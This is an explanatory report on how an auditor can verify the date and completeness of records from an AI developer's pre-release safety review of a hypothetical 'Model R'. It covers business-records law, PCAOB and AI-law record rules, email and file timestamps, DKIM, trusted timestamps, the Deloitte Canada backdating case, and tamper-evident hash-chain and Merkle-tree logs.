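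If the September analysis finds dangerous answers that the March scores missed, the auditor learns something about the quality of the tests but little about whether the review took place.

### Records prepared for a dispute

When the person who made a company's record is not in court to answer questions, US federal courts normally exclude the record as *hearsay*, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it states is true. Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for business records. According to the rule's text in Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a study guide, someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, "at or near the time". The organisation must also have kept it in the course of a regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. A custodian or other qualified witness has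 to confirm that these conditions were met, in testimony or by certificate. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that its source or the way it was made is not trustworthy.

*§ 33.10 Business Records*, part of a legal treatise, quotes the drafters of the business records rule, who based their trust in routine records on systematic checking, habits of precision, the business's own reliance on its records, and employees' duty to be accurate. These reasons depend little on the honesty of any one employee. A developer with 30 memos in the same format for 30 releases can claim most of these advantages, but one whose only memo is the one in the audited file can claim few. A similar dispute in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware involved numerous service reports and a single "compliance spreadsheet". Regular practice is easier to show for the service reports.

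In the leading case, the US Supreme Court's *Palmer v. Hoffman* (Douglas, 1943), a record made promptly still failed the test. A train was in an accident at a level crossing in Massachusetts on the night of 25 December 1940. Two days later, the engineer gave a statement to an assistant superintendent of the railroad and a representative of the state's public utilities commission. He died before the trial, and the railroad offered the signed statement as a business record under a 1936 Act, a predecessor of Rule 803(6).

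In *Palmer v. Hoffman*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a railroad engineer's statement about an accident was not made "in the regular course" of business. He had direct knowledge of the accident and gave the statement two days later, so the delay was not the problem. The railroad needed payrolls and bills of lading to run trains, but not accident reports like this one. The Court wrote of such reports, "Their primary utility is in litigating, not in railroading." The Second Circuit, ruling earlier in the same case (*Hoffman v. Palmer*), had quoted an old shipping decision's remark that "the waves are almost always mountain high" in self-serving accounts of voyages.

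Courts have not excluded every accident report since. *Evidence-Hearsay-Admissbility of Accident Reports Under the Federal Business Records Act*, a law review note, describes a later case in which a seaman slipped on a walkway and his superior wrote a report that had to accompany the seaman's claim for compensation from the government. The trial judge excluded the report, but the appeals court reversed the decision and ordered a new trial. So a report needed for a claim may still be admissible, depending on who wrote it and why.

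An auditor does not have to exclude any record and can give a self-serving memo little weight, but should ask what the memo was for. If the manager needed it to decide on the release, the reviewer had a reason to get it right, since a mistake could lead to a bad decision. A memo that the company's lawyers commissioned on 14 March, after complaints about the model, would be almost as prompt, but its purpose would be closer to that of the engineer's statement.

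### The auditor's own file

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, an auditor's own file must show who did each piece of work and when they finished it, and who reviewed it and when. The auditor must finish the work before releasing the report, and then has at most 14 days to assemble the final file. After that, nobody may delete or discard anything from it, and the firm must keep it for seven years.

Until recently, auditors had 45 days to assemble their final documentation, according to the Federal Register (2024). Bramwell, in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*, reports two arguments for shortening this period. Electronic working papers take less time to assemble, and a shorter period gives auditors less opportunity to alter the file improperly. The largest firms had to comply with the change for audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December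 2024, and the others a year later.

The 14 days are for assembling the file and do not extend the time for doing the work. The standard allows later additions, with no final deadline, if each shows the date, the preparer's name and the reason for adding it. These are the same details that make a late entry honest. Under such a rule, Model R's developer would have closed the release file by 26 March, and the reviewer could still have added a memo on 3 September with those three details. Staff have less reason to backdate a missing document if they have a legitimate way to add it late.

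The PCAOB also requires auditors to keep information that contradicts their final conclusions, together with records of how they resolved differences of professional judgement. Under a similar rule, a release file would include a reviewer's objection that the model's release should be delayed, even if the manager overruled it. A file assembled afterwards to make the company look good would probably leave the objection out.

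### What AI law requires

The European Union's AI Act has its most specific record-keeping rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before putting the system on the market and to keep it up to date. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market (Article 18), but the minimum period for the automatic logs is only six months (Article 19), so the strongest kind of record on the scale may be the first to disappear.

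The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers the most capable general-purpose models, which are not high-risk under the EU's AI Act merely because they are powerful. Companies that sign the code normally have to give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the market. They must keep descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years afterwards. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, but may wait to compile that information until the AI Office asks for it. Messages and memos that staff wrote in March still count as records made at the time if the company compiles them in September, but an account of the decisions first written in September is a reconstruction. An inspector who receives a neat summary may find it hard to tell which of the two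 it is.

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. If a large developer materially changes its safety framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A company that redacts these documents must keep the unredacted information for five years. Singer and colleagues say California's framework inspired those in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, came closer to requiring records made at the time. It required large developers to record details of their safety tests when reasonably possible, and to keep them for as long as the model was in use plus five years. New York has since amended the Act to bring it closer to California's law.

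These deadlines mostly apply to documents that go to the public or a regulator. They do not cover when an internal review must be written up, so any deadline for the Model R memo comes from the company's own policy. That deadline could still have legal force in Illinois, where a large developer must comply with its own published framework. If the framework requires the reviewer to file a memo before each release, the auditor can treat a late memo as a deviation.

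### "Not documented, not done"

Auditors, nurses and laboratory inspectors often say that if work wasn't documented, it didn't happen. Applied strictly, this rule would require the auditor of Model R to conclude from a missing memo that there was no review. The rule has a practical justification, since the company controls its records and can reasonably be held responsible when they are missing. If reviewers could always explain afterward what happened, busy staff would soon stop writing memos.

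The maxim is false as a statement about the past, though, because people sometimes do careful work and forget to write it up. In the earlier invented figures, with the memo missing, there was still a 23% probability that a review had taken place at the company with weak controls. If the auditor then found the reviewer's frank email of 10 March, the probability would rise to about 92%, provided that the email really dates from March. Applying the maxim strictly can also do harm, because it makes an honest late entry worthless and so gives staff a reason to backdate records.

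The PCAOB sometimes lets auditors make up for gaps in their own files. If a missing document or anything else suggests that an auditor may have skipped some work, the auditor must use "persuasive other evidence" to demonstrate that the work was sufficient. An oral explanation alone is not enough, but it may clarify other written evidence. If the auditor succeeds, the next step is to consider what documentation to add, dated when it was actually added. Otherwise, the auditor has to deal with the matter as a deficiency in the audit.

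The same approach would suit a release review. The auditor can use the reviewer's recollection to find March records that were not made for an audit, such as a message about a particular test result or a system log showing that the reviewer opened the results on 10 March. The auditor can also look for effects of the review. If engineers added a safeguard on 11 March and their ticket refers to a concern the reviewer raised, the review is the most likely explanation for the ticket.

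The auditor should still report separately on the review and on the record of it. If the policy requires a written memo and there is none, the company broke that part of its policy even if the review took place. One missing memo may be an oversight if there is good evidence that the review happened. If memos are missing for five of the last eight releases, the auditor should not accept oversight as the explanation and has reason to doubt that the company is running the control at all.

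## Dates on files, emails and code commits

If a developer requires a memo before every release, an auditor can check compliance only by establishing when the reviewer wrote the memo. The date on a record may come from the writer, the writer's computer or a server that the writer cannot control. The auditor needs to know which, because whoever controls the source can set a false date.

Even a genuine date usually sets only an earliest or a latest limit on when a record was made. Suppose a colleague received a copy of the Model R memo on 10 April. The memo existed by then, but it could have been an hour or a month old. If it quotes a test that finished at 14:00 on 9 March, the reviewer completed the memo after that time, perhaps months later. The auditor therefore looks for both the earliest and the latest time at which the reviewer could have completed it. The evidence proves the company's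 account only if the latest possible time falls before the release at 17:00 UTC on 12 March.

### Documents, tickets and code

The table gives the usual behaviour of the common sources, though products differ in detail.

| Date | What sets it | What it proves | What can change it innocently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date typed in a document | The writer, or a date field in a template | What date the writer claimed | A field that updates when someone opens the file |
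| File creation and modification times | The clock of the computer that holds the file | Little alone, since a user can reset them | Copying, unzipping or restoring from a backup |
| Version history on a hosted platform | The platform's server | That the text was on the platform by then | Importing or duplicating the document |
| Ticket history | The tracking software's server | Which account changed the ticket, and when | Moving to new software, or a bulk update |
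| Git author and committer dates | The programmer's computer | What its clock showed, or what the programmer entered | Reorganising the code's history |
| Push record | The code-hosting platform's server | That the code was on the platform by then | Working offline and uploading later |

File times can make a genuine record look older or newer than it is. Copying a file in Windows normally gives the copy a new creation time but keeps the old modification time, so the copy appears to have been modified before it was created. Word processors also store a creation date inside the document, and copies keep that date. A reviewer who starts each memo by duplicating the last one may produce a genuine memo from March 2026 with an internal creation date from 2024. A forger can set most of these times to any value with free software, so file times that match the date typed in a document are only weak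 evidence that the date is correct.

A hosted platform such as Google Docs or SharePoint provides better evidence, because its own server dates each saved version and ordinary users cannot edit the history. If the version saved on 10 March contains the full text of the memo, the text existed by then. The history begins only when the document reaches the platform, so a memo that the reviewer wrote on a laptop in March and uploaded in September would have no versions from before September. Some platforms also merge or discard old versions to save space.

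A ticket's history can show that an account moved the Model R ticket to "approved" at 15:25 on 11 March, but the account may belong to an automated process that approves any ticket with all its boxes ticked. If the ticket has a "review date" field, a person probably typed that date, so the auditor should check when they entered it.

Programmers mostly keep code in Git, software that stores each set of changes as a *commit*. Each commit has an author date, for when the programmer first made the change, and a committer date, for when somebody last rewrote the commit. Programmers often rewrite commits to tidy the history before sharing it. This normally updates only the committer date, so a gap of weeks between the two dates may be harmless. Both dates come from the programmer's computer, and Git lets the programmer set either by hand, so the auditor should look for the hosting platform's record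 of the *push*, the upload that sent the commit to the shared server. If engineers claim to have added a safeguard on 11 March but pushed it on 4 September, the commit's dates do not prove that it existed at a release between those days.

### Clocks

A correct date can still mislead a reader who does not know the time zone. Suppose Model R was released at 17:00 UTC on 12 March, and someone in San Francisco saved a document at 10:30 local time that day. The document was saved at 17:30 UTC, half an hour after the release, but a reader who took the displayed time as UTC would place it six and a half hours before. The auditor should convert every time to UTC before putting the records in order. Computer clocks also drift unless they synchronise with a reliable source, but this rarely matters unless two events are minutes apart.

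Deliberate changes to a clock matter far more than accidental errors. Until November 2016, auditors at the Canadian firm in the Deloitte accounting network could choose the date of their sign-off when they had prepared or reviewed a working paper. The firm then updated its software to enter the date automatically. But according to the Canadian Public Accountability Board's *Order* (2021), the software took the date from the auditor's own computer, and some auditors set their clocks back before signing off, which produced a false date.

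On 29 September 2021 the PCAOB fined Deloitte Canada $350,000 for failures of quality control. It found backdating in at least six audits and two quarterly reviews performed under its standards, according to its order, which is quoted at length in Going Concern's *Deloitte Canada Fined $350,000 By the PCAOB For Fudging Audit Workpapers*. Some auditors had also deleted and replaced sign-offs so that the reviewer's date would fall after the preparer's. The Canadian Public Accountability Board, which oversees the auditors of companies that report to Canadian securities regulators, found backdating in the firm's work for 29 such companies. Deloitte neither admitted nor denied either regulator's findings.

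The fullest account of backdating is the *Settlement Agreement* between Deloitte and CPA Ontario, which regulates accountants in the province. It records 930 backdated sign-offs in at least 39 audits, including audits of private companies. Staff at Deloitte's national office had foreseen that auditors could change their computer clocks, but concluded that they could not prevent or detect it. They also decided not to ban it explicitly because they feared that would spread the idea. After an auditor complained in February 2018, the firm found a way to lock the clocks within a few weeks, although at least one partner continued backdating until May.

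Software that checked the files for errors had encouraged the practice. It flagged missing sign-offs and reviews dated before the work they covered. According to the Canadian Public Accountability Board, a team member would often run the program and then direct colleagues, including partners, to insert the missing sign-offs with earlier dates. The dates in the resulting files were in the right order because somebody had edited the files. The four records in the Model R file are also in the right order, but an auditor would expect that whether the file was honest or had been carefully altered.

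Investigators could not establish how widespread the backdating was. Event logs on the auditors' computers recorded clock changes but went back six months at most, and the backdating had lasted well over a year. Deloitte's investigators found most cases by reviewing about 83,000 emails, which misses anyone who backdated without writing about it. The logs also could not show whether the work was late. They showed how long each clock had been wrong, in some cases up to two hours, but an auditor could have worked for hours with the correct time and then set the clock back briefly to sign. The investigators reported their findings only orally, which CPA Ontario thought might have made the firm's reporting less thorough.

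Deloitte auditors backdated sign-offs on their work, and the firm admitted breaching the profession's code of conduct and paid C$1.59 million in fines and costs (CPA Ontario, 2023). The auditors said they had wanted the sign-off to show when they did the work, and Deloitte concluded that they had "tried to do the right thing but in the wrong way". However, CPA Ontario's investigators found that in many cases the chosen date was not the date the auditor had completed the work. More than half of the identified backdating took place after the firm had issued its report on the client's accounts. An auditor who signs late is expected to keep the real date and add a note saying when the work was done.

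An AI developer's approval software could have the same flaw. The auditor should ask whether the date of a sign-off comes from the user's laptop or from a server. With the company's permission, the auditor can test the answer by setting a laptop's clock back and approving a dummy release. If the dates come from laptops, the auditor should compare each one with the time the server received the sign-off.

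### The sign-off email

An email has several dates. Most mail programs display the one set by the sender's device, which will be wrong if the device's clock is wrong. Each server that handles the message then normally records the time by its own clock in the *header*, the technical information above the text. A short gap between the sender's date and the first server's is normal, and a gap of some hours may only mean that the sender was on a plane. If the sender's date is 11 March and the first server received the message on 4 September, the auditor should suspect that somebody backdated it.

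A forger can invent an email's header lines as well as its text, and an administrator may be able to import a saved message into a mailbox with whatever dates it contains. The servers' delivery logs are a separate check, because a message that passed through a server should have a log entry with the same message identifier. Companies often keep these logs for a limited time. If Model R's developer kept them for six months, the entry for 11 March would disappear around 11 September, ten days after the company learned of the audit. The auditor should therefore ask the company to preserve its logs before asking for anything else.

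#### What a DKIM signature covers

Many emails also carry a cryptographic signature that helps mail servers reject messages falsely claiming to come from a particular organisation. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, 2011) sets out the standard for these signatures. The sending server computes a hash of the message body, a short fingerprint that changes if the body changes. It combines the hash with selected header fields and signs the result with a private key that only the sending organisation should hold. The receiving server fetches the matching public key from the sender's entry in the domain name system. If the signature matches, the signed parts have not changed since the organisation's server signed them.

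The body includes any attachments, so a valid signature on an email with the memo attached would also protect the memo. An auditor would still need to check how much of the email was signed. The signer may have limited the signature to the first part of the body, in which case someone could add text after that point. The signature also covers only the header fields the signer listed, which may not include the sender's date. The standard recommends adding the time of signing but does not require it, and the signature identifies an organisation, not necessarily a person.

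DKIM helps recipients detect email forged by outsiders, but an auditor may need to detect email backdated by the sender. A company that runs its own mail server and still has the signing key it used in March could write a message in September, date it 11 March and sign it with that key. The signature is much stronger evidence if an outside provider runs the mail and holds the key, because the company would then need the provider's help to backdate a signature.

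#### Old keys and internal mail

Organisations periodically replace, or *rotate*, their DKIM keys. Crocker advises them to keep the old public key available for a reasonable period so that recipients can still check recent mail, after which they may remove it. The key needed to check a message from March may therefore be gone by September. An auditor who cannot verify the signature should not infer forgery because, as Crocker notes, there is no general way to find out whether an invalid signature was ever valid. *The DKIM Public Key Archive* describes a collection of about a million old public keys that can help, but the collection relies on users to contribute the names of the keys in their own inboxes, so it may lack the keys of a company whose correspondents never contributed.

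Some engineers want old email signatures to stop serving as proof of authenticity. Specter, Park and Green point out in *KeyForge* that DKIM lets anyone who breaks into a mailbox prove that the stolen messages are authentic, which helps blackmailers. In *Ok Google*, Green asked Google to rotate its keys and publish the old private ones. Anyone could then forge a matching signature, so a signature on a leaked email would no longer prove the email authentic. The blogger diziet (2023), in *DKIM*, recommends the same practice to mail administrators. According to the documentation for *dkim-rotate*, a tool that automates it, leaked emails become deniable within days.

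Publishing old email signing keys protects privacy by making messages deniable. That is a good reason to do it for ordinary mail, but a company has little reason to want its release approvals to be deniable. It can publish the private key and still preserve the approvals as evidence if it first saves each approval email with the public key and has them timestamped by an outside service. The auditor would then know that the signature existed at a time when outsiders could not have forged it.

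None of this helps if the email was never signed with DKIM. The standard lets senders choose which messages to sign, and some companies do not sign mail between their own employees, which may never leave the company's system. The Model R sign-off went from a manager to the release team, so a missing DKIM signature would not be surprising.

#### The server's copy

When someone forwards an email, the mail program creates a new message, and the original's date, sender and body usually become ordinary text that the person forwarding it can edit. Any DKIM signature on the forwarded message applies to the new message and does not authenticate the original. An export of the original from the server keeps the full header, the message identifier and the attachments. The auditor should ask for an export of all messages between the reviewer, the manager and the release team from 9 to 12 March, not only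 the sign-off, because a genuine approval usually has questions before it and replies after it.

#### What the manager approved

A secure date on an approval email is of little use if the auditor cannot tell which version of the model was approved. A developer may save several versions in the week of a release, and engineers may change the model after the tests. If the manager wrote "Model R approved" on 11 March, the approval could refer to the version tested on 9 March, while the company released a version saved on the morning of 12 March. The email should therefore identify the version exactly, for example by the hash of the model's files, which the auditor can compare with the hash of the released model.

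The email should also show which findings the manager had seen. A link to the memo is weaker evidence than an attachment, because someone can edit the linked document after the approval. An attached memo must also have existed by the time the server received the email. If the manager replied only "Approved", the auditor also needs the message being answered, preferably from the server, because the quoted text under a reply can be edited. If the manager approved the release on condition that engineers switched on a particular filter, the auditor needs evidence that they did so before 17:00 on 12 March.

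### Trusted timestamps

A company can avoid most of these problems by having an independent service confirm that a record existed at a particular time. The usual method is a *trusted timestamp*, a signed statement that a given hash existed at a given time. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, define the standard procedure, known as RFC 3161. For the Model R memo it would work as follows:

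1. On 10 March the company's software computes the hash of the finished memo.
2. It sends the hash to the timestamping service, usually with a random number that the service must return, so that nobody can substitute an old reply.
3. The service checks that the hash has the right length and adds the time and a unique serial number. It signs the result with a key that it uses for nothing else.
4. The software checks the reply and stores this signed *token* with the memo.
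5. In September the auditor computes the hash of the memo again, compares it with the hash in the token, and verifies the service's signature.

If the memo's hash matches the one in the timestamp token, the memo existed in exactly that form by the time in the token. Changing a single comma would produce a different hash. The timestamping service receives only the hash, and nobody can recover the text from it, so a company can timestamp confidential records without disclosing them.

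For the same reason, the service cannot check whether the memo is true. The token also does not identify who requested it. A company could obtain tokens for two memos, one in favour of release and one against, and later show the auditor only the one that suited it. To detect the missing memo, the auditor needs a log that makes deletions visible.

A token may also state how accurate its time is. If the time is 16:59:58 on 12 March and the accuracy is three seconds, the service may have issued the token as late as 17:00:01, so the token does not prove that the memo existed before the release. Unless the service guarantees the order of its tokens, the times on two tokens, each accurate to three seconds, must differ by more than six seconds before the auditor can tell which token came first.

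The auditor also has to trust the service's key. Anyone who stole it could issue tokens with any date, so Adams and colleagues treat every token signed with a stolen key as untrustworthy. As safeguards, they suggest keeping a complete list of the tokens the service has issued and getting a second token from a different service. Cryptography also weakens over time, so a company that must keep a record for ten years should have its old tokens timestamped again before that happens. The standard allows an organisation to run a timestamping service for its own use, but a company under audit that did so would control the key, and its tokens would be little stronger as evidence than its other internal records.

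Under the European Union's eIDAS Regulation (No 910/2014), courts must presume that a *qualified* timestamp gives the correct time and that the data it covers is intact, but they need not presume that what the record says is true. A party that disputes the date has to produce evidence against it. A qualified timestamp must come from a provider that national authorities supervise, use an accurate time source linked to UTC, and bind the time to the data so that later changes are detectable. Courts cannot reject other timestamps merely because they are not qualified, but the party relying on one may have to prove that the service was reliable.

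### The earliest possible date

A timestamp gives only the latest date on which a file could have been created. A company could still reuse an old record, for instance by presenting test results from an earlier version of the model as if they were new. To rule this out, the auditor needs something in the file that nobody could have known before a certain time.

A photograph of a hostage holding that day's newspaper cannot have been taken before the paper came out. A *randomness beacon*, a public service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals, can help date a test in the same way. Suppose the testing software uses the number published at 09:00 on 9 March to choose which questions to put to Model R, and saves the number in the log. Nobody could have known the number earlier, so the test must have run after 09:00. If the software then obtains a trusted timestamp for the log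 at 11:30, the test took place between 09:00 and 11:30, whatever the company's own clocks showed.

The number has to affect the work itself. If the reviewer just pastes it at the top of a memo, it shows only that somebody saved that version after 09:00, and the rest of the text could be a year old. The number also doesn't rule out backdating, because someone writing a memo in September can look up the number for 9 March and insert it. Without a timestamp from March, an auditor can't tell from the number whether the record was made late.

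### The Model R email and memo

Nobody obtained a trusted timestamp for the Model R records in March, so the auditor has to rely on what the company's systems kept. The auditor watches an administrator export the sign-off email, which the server recorded at 15:20 UTC on 11 March, 25 hours and 40 minutes before the release. If an outside provider runs the mail server, the company could hardly have inserted the message in September without the provider's help, so the auditor can accept the time with some confidence. If the company runs the server, the auditor should also look for the email in the delivery log and in the recipients' mailboxes. The email has no attachment, so it dates the approval but not the memo.

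The memo is dated 10 March, but the first version saved on its hosted platform is from 3 September, two days after the company learned of the audit. That version shows only that the memo existed by 3 September, so an auditor can't conclude from it alone that the reviewer wrote the memo that day and backdated it. If the company moved its documents to the platform on 3 September, every document it moved might have a history beginning that day, including genuine memos from March.

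The company can support that explanation if it is true. Other documents from the same folder should also have histories that start on 3 September, and the staff who moved them should have a ticket or log of the work. If only the memo's history starts then, a general move does not explain the date. The old system, or a backup of it, may still hold the earlier version. A complete backup from April that contains the memo would prove that the memo existed by April, but not that it existed before the release. If the backup contains the rest of the folder but not the memo, the company would need to explain why.

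When somebody types a memo on a hosted platform, the version history usually shows the text growing over minutes or hours, with sentences added and removed. If the Model R memo grew this way during the afternoon of 3 September, somebody was composing it then, and a move between systems cannot explain that pattern. If the first saved version already contains the whole text, the company may have imported it, or the reviewer may have pasted it from a file written the day before.

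While these checks continue, the auditor should compute the hashes of all four records and obtain timestamps for them, so that nobody can replace a record unnoticed during the audit. A company that forbids copying might still allow this, because a hash does not reveal the text. If no earlier copy turns up, the auditor can establish only that the memo existed by 3 September, 175 days after the release.

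## Tamper-evident logs and what they leave out

A trusted timestamp covers one record at a time and cannot show that another is missing. A *tamper-evident log* links records so that anyone who checks it can detect later changes, including deletions. The developer of Model R kept its evaluation log in this form and sent the log's current hash to an outside archive every Monday at 00:00 UTC.

### Hash chains

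The simplest tamper-evident log is a *hash chain*, in which the hash of each entry covers the entry's own text and the hash of the entry before it. If eₙ is the nth entry and H is the hash function, then:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ followed by eₙ)

The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed value, usually a row of zeros, in place of the previous hash. Suppose a log holds a cybersecurity test, then a biology test, then a persuasion test. If somebody later lowers the biology score, that entry no longer matches its stored hash. Correcting the stored hash only moves the mismatch to the persuasion test, because the software used the old hash to compute that entry's hash. The forger has to recompute every hash from the biology test to the end of the log. Deleting, inserting or swapping entries also forces the forger to recompute the later hashes.

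The last hash in the chain, called the *head*, commits the company to the whole log. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that two different logs cannot have the same head unless somebody finds a *collision*, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. For logs of equal length, the argument starts at the head and works backwards. If the heads match, then either the last entries and the hashes before them also match, or there is a collision. In the first case, the same reasoning applies one entry earlier. Because the logs differ somewhere, repeating this step must eventually reveal a collision, and nobody has found one for SHA-256, the usual hash function.

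The proof protects an auditor who already holds the head, but not one who receives both the log and its head from the company in September. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) edited, reordered, deleted or inserted an entry in each of 2,000 newly built logs, and the software detected every alteration. But these tests did not rebuild the rest of the chain afterwards, which Nakrani acknowledges somebody who controls the storage could do. At the recording speed Nakrani measured, rebuilding a log of 100,000 entries would take about four seconds.

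Changes at the end of a hash chain can go undetected even if the forger is careless. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. With a hash chain alone, their software caught the changes at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, because no later entry contains its hash. A company could delete an unwelcome final test result and leave a shorter chain that still verifies, unless someone outside the company had a copy of the original chain's final hash.

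### Merkle trees

With a hash chain, an auditor who wants to check only the biology test against a head lodged months later needs every entry in between, and the company may not want to show hundreds of thousands of unrelated results. A *Merkle tree* shortens the check. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until a single hash remains, called the *root*.

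In a log of eight entries, an auditor who holds the root and entry 3 needs only three more hashes:

1. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4.
2. The auditor combines that result with the joint hash of entries 1 and 2.
3. The auditor combines that result with the joint hash of entries 5 to 8, and compares the answer with the root.

If the two match, entry 3 was in the log in exactly that form when the software computed the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to this *proof of inclusion*. A million entries is about 20 doublings, so the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256's 32-byte hashes.

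An auditor should ask how the logging program handles a level of the tree with an odd number of hashes. Many programs repeat the last hash, so a log of three entries has the same root as the same log with its last entry recorded twice. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, avoids this ambiguity by signing the number of entries together with the root.

The proof discloses only hashes of the other entries, but an auditor can sometimes work out an entry from its hash. If the entry can only be "pass" or "fail", plus details the auditor already knows, the auditor can hash both versions and see which one matches. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt every entry with its own key, so a company can reveal three entries out of a thousand. Their scheme assumes that the company cooperates. A court that compelled it to hand over the key for a batch could read everything in the batch.

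### Append-only storage and anchoring

A company can also try to prevent changes. Append-only storage accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones, and write-once storage also blocks deletion, usually until a set retention period ends. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audit. That is reasonable if the storage administrators are independent of the teams that test and release models. An outside auditor has less reason to rely on this setup, because the company chose and configured the storage and could have copied an edited log into a fresh system.

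*Anchoring* addresses this by storing the log's current hash with an outside party. The auditor gets the hash from that party, recomputes it from the company's log and compares the two. They will differ if anyone has changed an entry that predates the anchor.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several ways to do this. If the company only signs the hash, the auditor still has to trust the company's signing key. The company can instead use a timestamping service or a *transparency log*, which is a public append-only log that another organisation runs. Both work well if everyone concerned already accepts the organisation that runs them. A public blockchain doesn't require that agreement, because any reader can look up the hash. This helps when two companies dispute what one company's AI agent did to the other, but an audit rarely needs it. The researchers acknowledge that a transparency log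 or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor, and they did not test their blockchain method against either.

Cloud providers also offer tamper-evident logs for their own services. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, records activity in a customer's account and produces a chain of hashes that the customer can use later to check whether the logs were changed. The customer has to trust Amazon, which an auditor may well accept if the AI developer is unrelated to Amazon. But if the developer runs its own cloud, as Google does, the company under audit would control the evidence.

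An anchor preserves only the log's hash. If the company loses the log, the auditor can tell that some log existed at the time of the anchor but cannot recover any of its entries. The company therefore has to keep the records as well, preferably with a copy that its release team cannot delete.

### Two versions of the same log

Suppose the developer keeps two evaluation logs that are identical up to 9 March, but only one contains a failed biology test. It shows that log to a government body that has already heard about the failure, and the other to its auditor. Both logs pass verification, since each is a complete and properly built chain. Kao's proof does not rule this out, because the two logs have different heads.

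Engineers call this *equivocation*, or a fork. Bindschaedler and colleagues forked their test log at ten points. Their software detected none of the forks from the hash chain and Merkle tree alone, but it detected all ten once it could compare the forked log with anchored hashes.

The government body and the auditor could discover the fork by comparing the roots they received, but they may never talk to each other, so an independent *witness* can do the comparison for them. The witness keeps the last root it received from the company. When a new root arrives, the witness asks for proof that the new log begins with the entire old one. Merkle trees keep this proof short, too. After checking the proof, the witness countersigns the new root. If readers accept only countersigned roots, a company that wants to show two logs needs the witness to sign both, and using several unrelated witnesses makes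 the fraud harder still. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that helps browser makers and website owners spot fraudulent website certificates, uses such proofs on a large scale.

An anchor on a public blockchain is independent evidence only if readers know which account belongs to the company. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, if one account posts two conflicting anchors, the earlier is valid and the later is evidence of misconduct. But a company with two accounts could anchor a different log from each. The auditor should therefore find out when and where the company announced its account, and should obtain the anchors without the company's help. In the Model R case, the auditor should likewise ask the archive for every hash it ever received from the developer, including any the developer did not mention.

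### What three systems cost to run

Several researchers published designs for tamper-evident AI records in 2026. The three papers below measure different kinds of overhead, mostly with artificial workloads on single machines, so none of the figures shows how a system would perform across a large developer's operations.

The Agent Flight Recorder is a prototype that logs the actions of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with software tools. Each entry can include the action the model proposed, the rules the software checked, any human approval, the command that ran and its result. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds to record an entry with every protection in place, against about 20 for plain logging, and each entry took up 512 bytes instead of 272. For 100,000 entries, anchored to a blockchain after every 100, they projected fees of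 $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computation each anchor required but assumed the prices, which fluctuate.

AuditWeave, Nakrani's software library, took about 22 microseconds per entry and checked a chain of 100,000 entries in 1.21 seconds. It is most useful to an auditor because each entry can link to the earlier entries it depends on. An auditor can start from a release decision and follow the links back to the manager's approval, then to the review, and then to the test results the reviewer used. The library can also record a document's hash in place of its text.

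Beshane measured the overhead of confirming that an entry has reached the disk. A program normally hands data to the operating system, which may write it to the disk a little later. If the machine loses power after the program reports an entry as recorded but before it reaches the disk, the entry is lost, and the remaining chain does not show that it is missing. Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, logs a filter's decisions on requests to an AI system and returns a signed receipt for each. The receipt shows whether the software waited for the disk.

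On one computer, the prototype handled about 27,193 requests a second without waiting for the disk and about 242 when it waited after every record. The median time per request rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. A release review produces perhaps a dozen entries, so nobody would notice the delay, and the developer should always use the slower setting. For a filter that screens every message from the public, an operator might reasonably choose the faster setting and accept that a crash could erase the last few entries.

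A reviewer who keeps the receipt for a review can also use it later to challenge the company to produce the matching entry. If the company cannot, the auditor knows that the entry is missing, even if it disappeared before the next anchor. To check the receipt, the auditor must get the company's public key from an independent source, because a forger can sign a false receipt with a new key and supply that key with it.

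### Entries that are false from the start

Hashes protect whatever the software or its user entered, whether or not it is correct. Nakrani's guarantees assume honest recording, and Beshane's prototype does not verify the time, user or model name that another program supplies to it. Suppose an engineer tests an older version of the model on 9 March and mistakenly labels the result "Model R". Even if the entry is in an intact hash chain that was anchored promptly, an auditor who checks every hash will learn only that the entry has not been changed, and will not detect the wrong label.

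Records of human approval are particularly easy to falsify, because software can write "approved by" followed by any name. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approver cryptographically sign the specific action, so that an administrator cannot add an approval in someone else's name. Once an intruder fully controls the machine that writes the log, nobody can rely on its later entries, though anchored entries from before the break-in remain protected.

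A tamper-evident log still makes dishonesty riskier, because someone who falsifies a test entry has to commit to a false account before knowing which emails, tickets or staff recollections an auditor will compare with it.

### Events that never reach the log

*Completeness*, whether the records include everything they should, is the hardest property to establish from a log. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that they do not attempt to establish it. Their software cannot record an action that bypasses it, and the omission leaves no trace in the log. If an analyst runs the biology test four times on a private machine and a fifth time through the official system, the log contains one test and its chain is intact.

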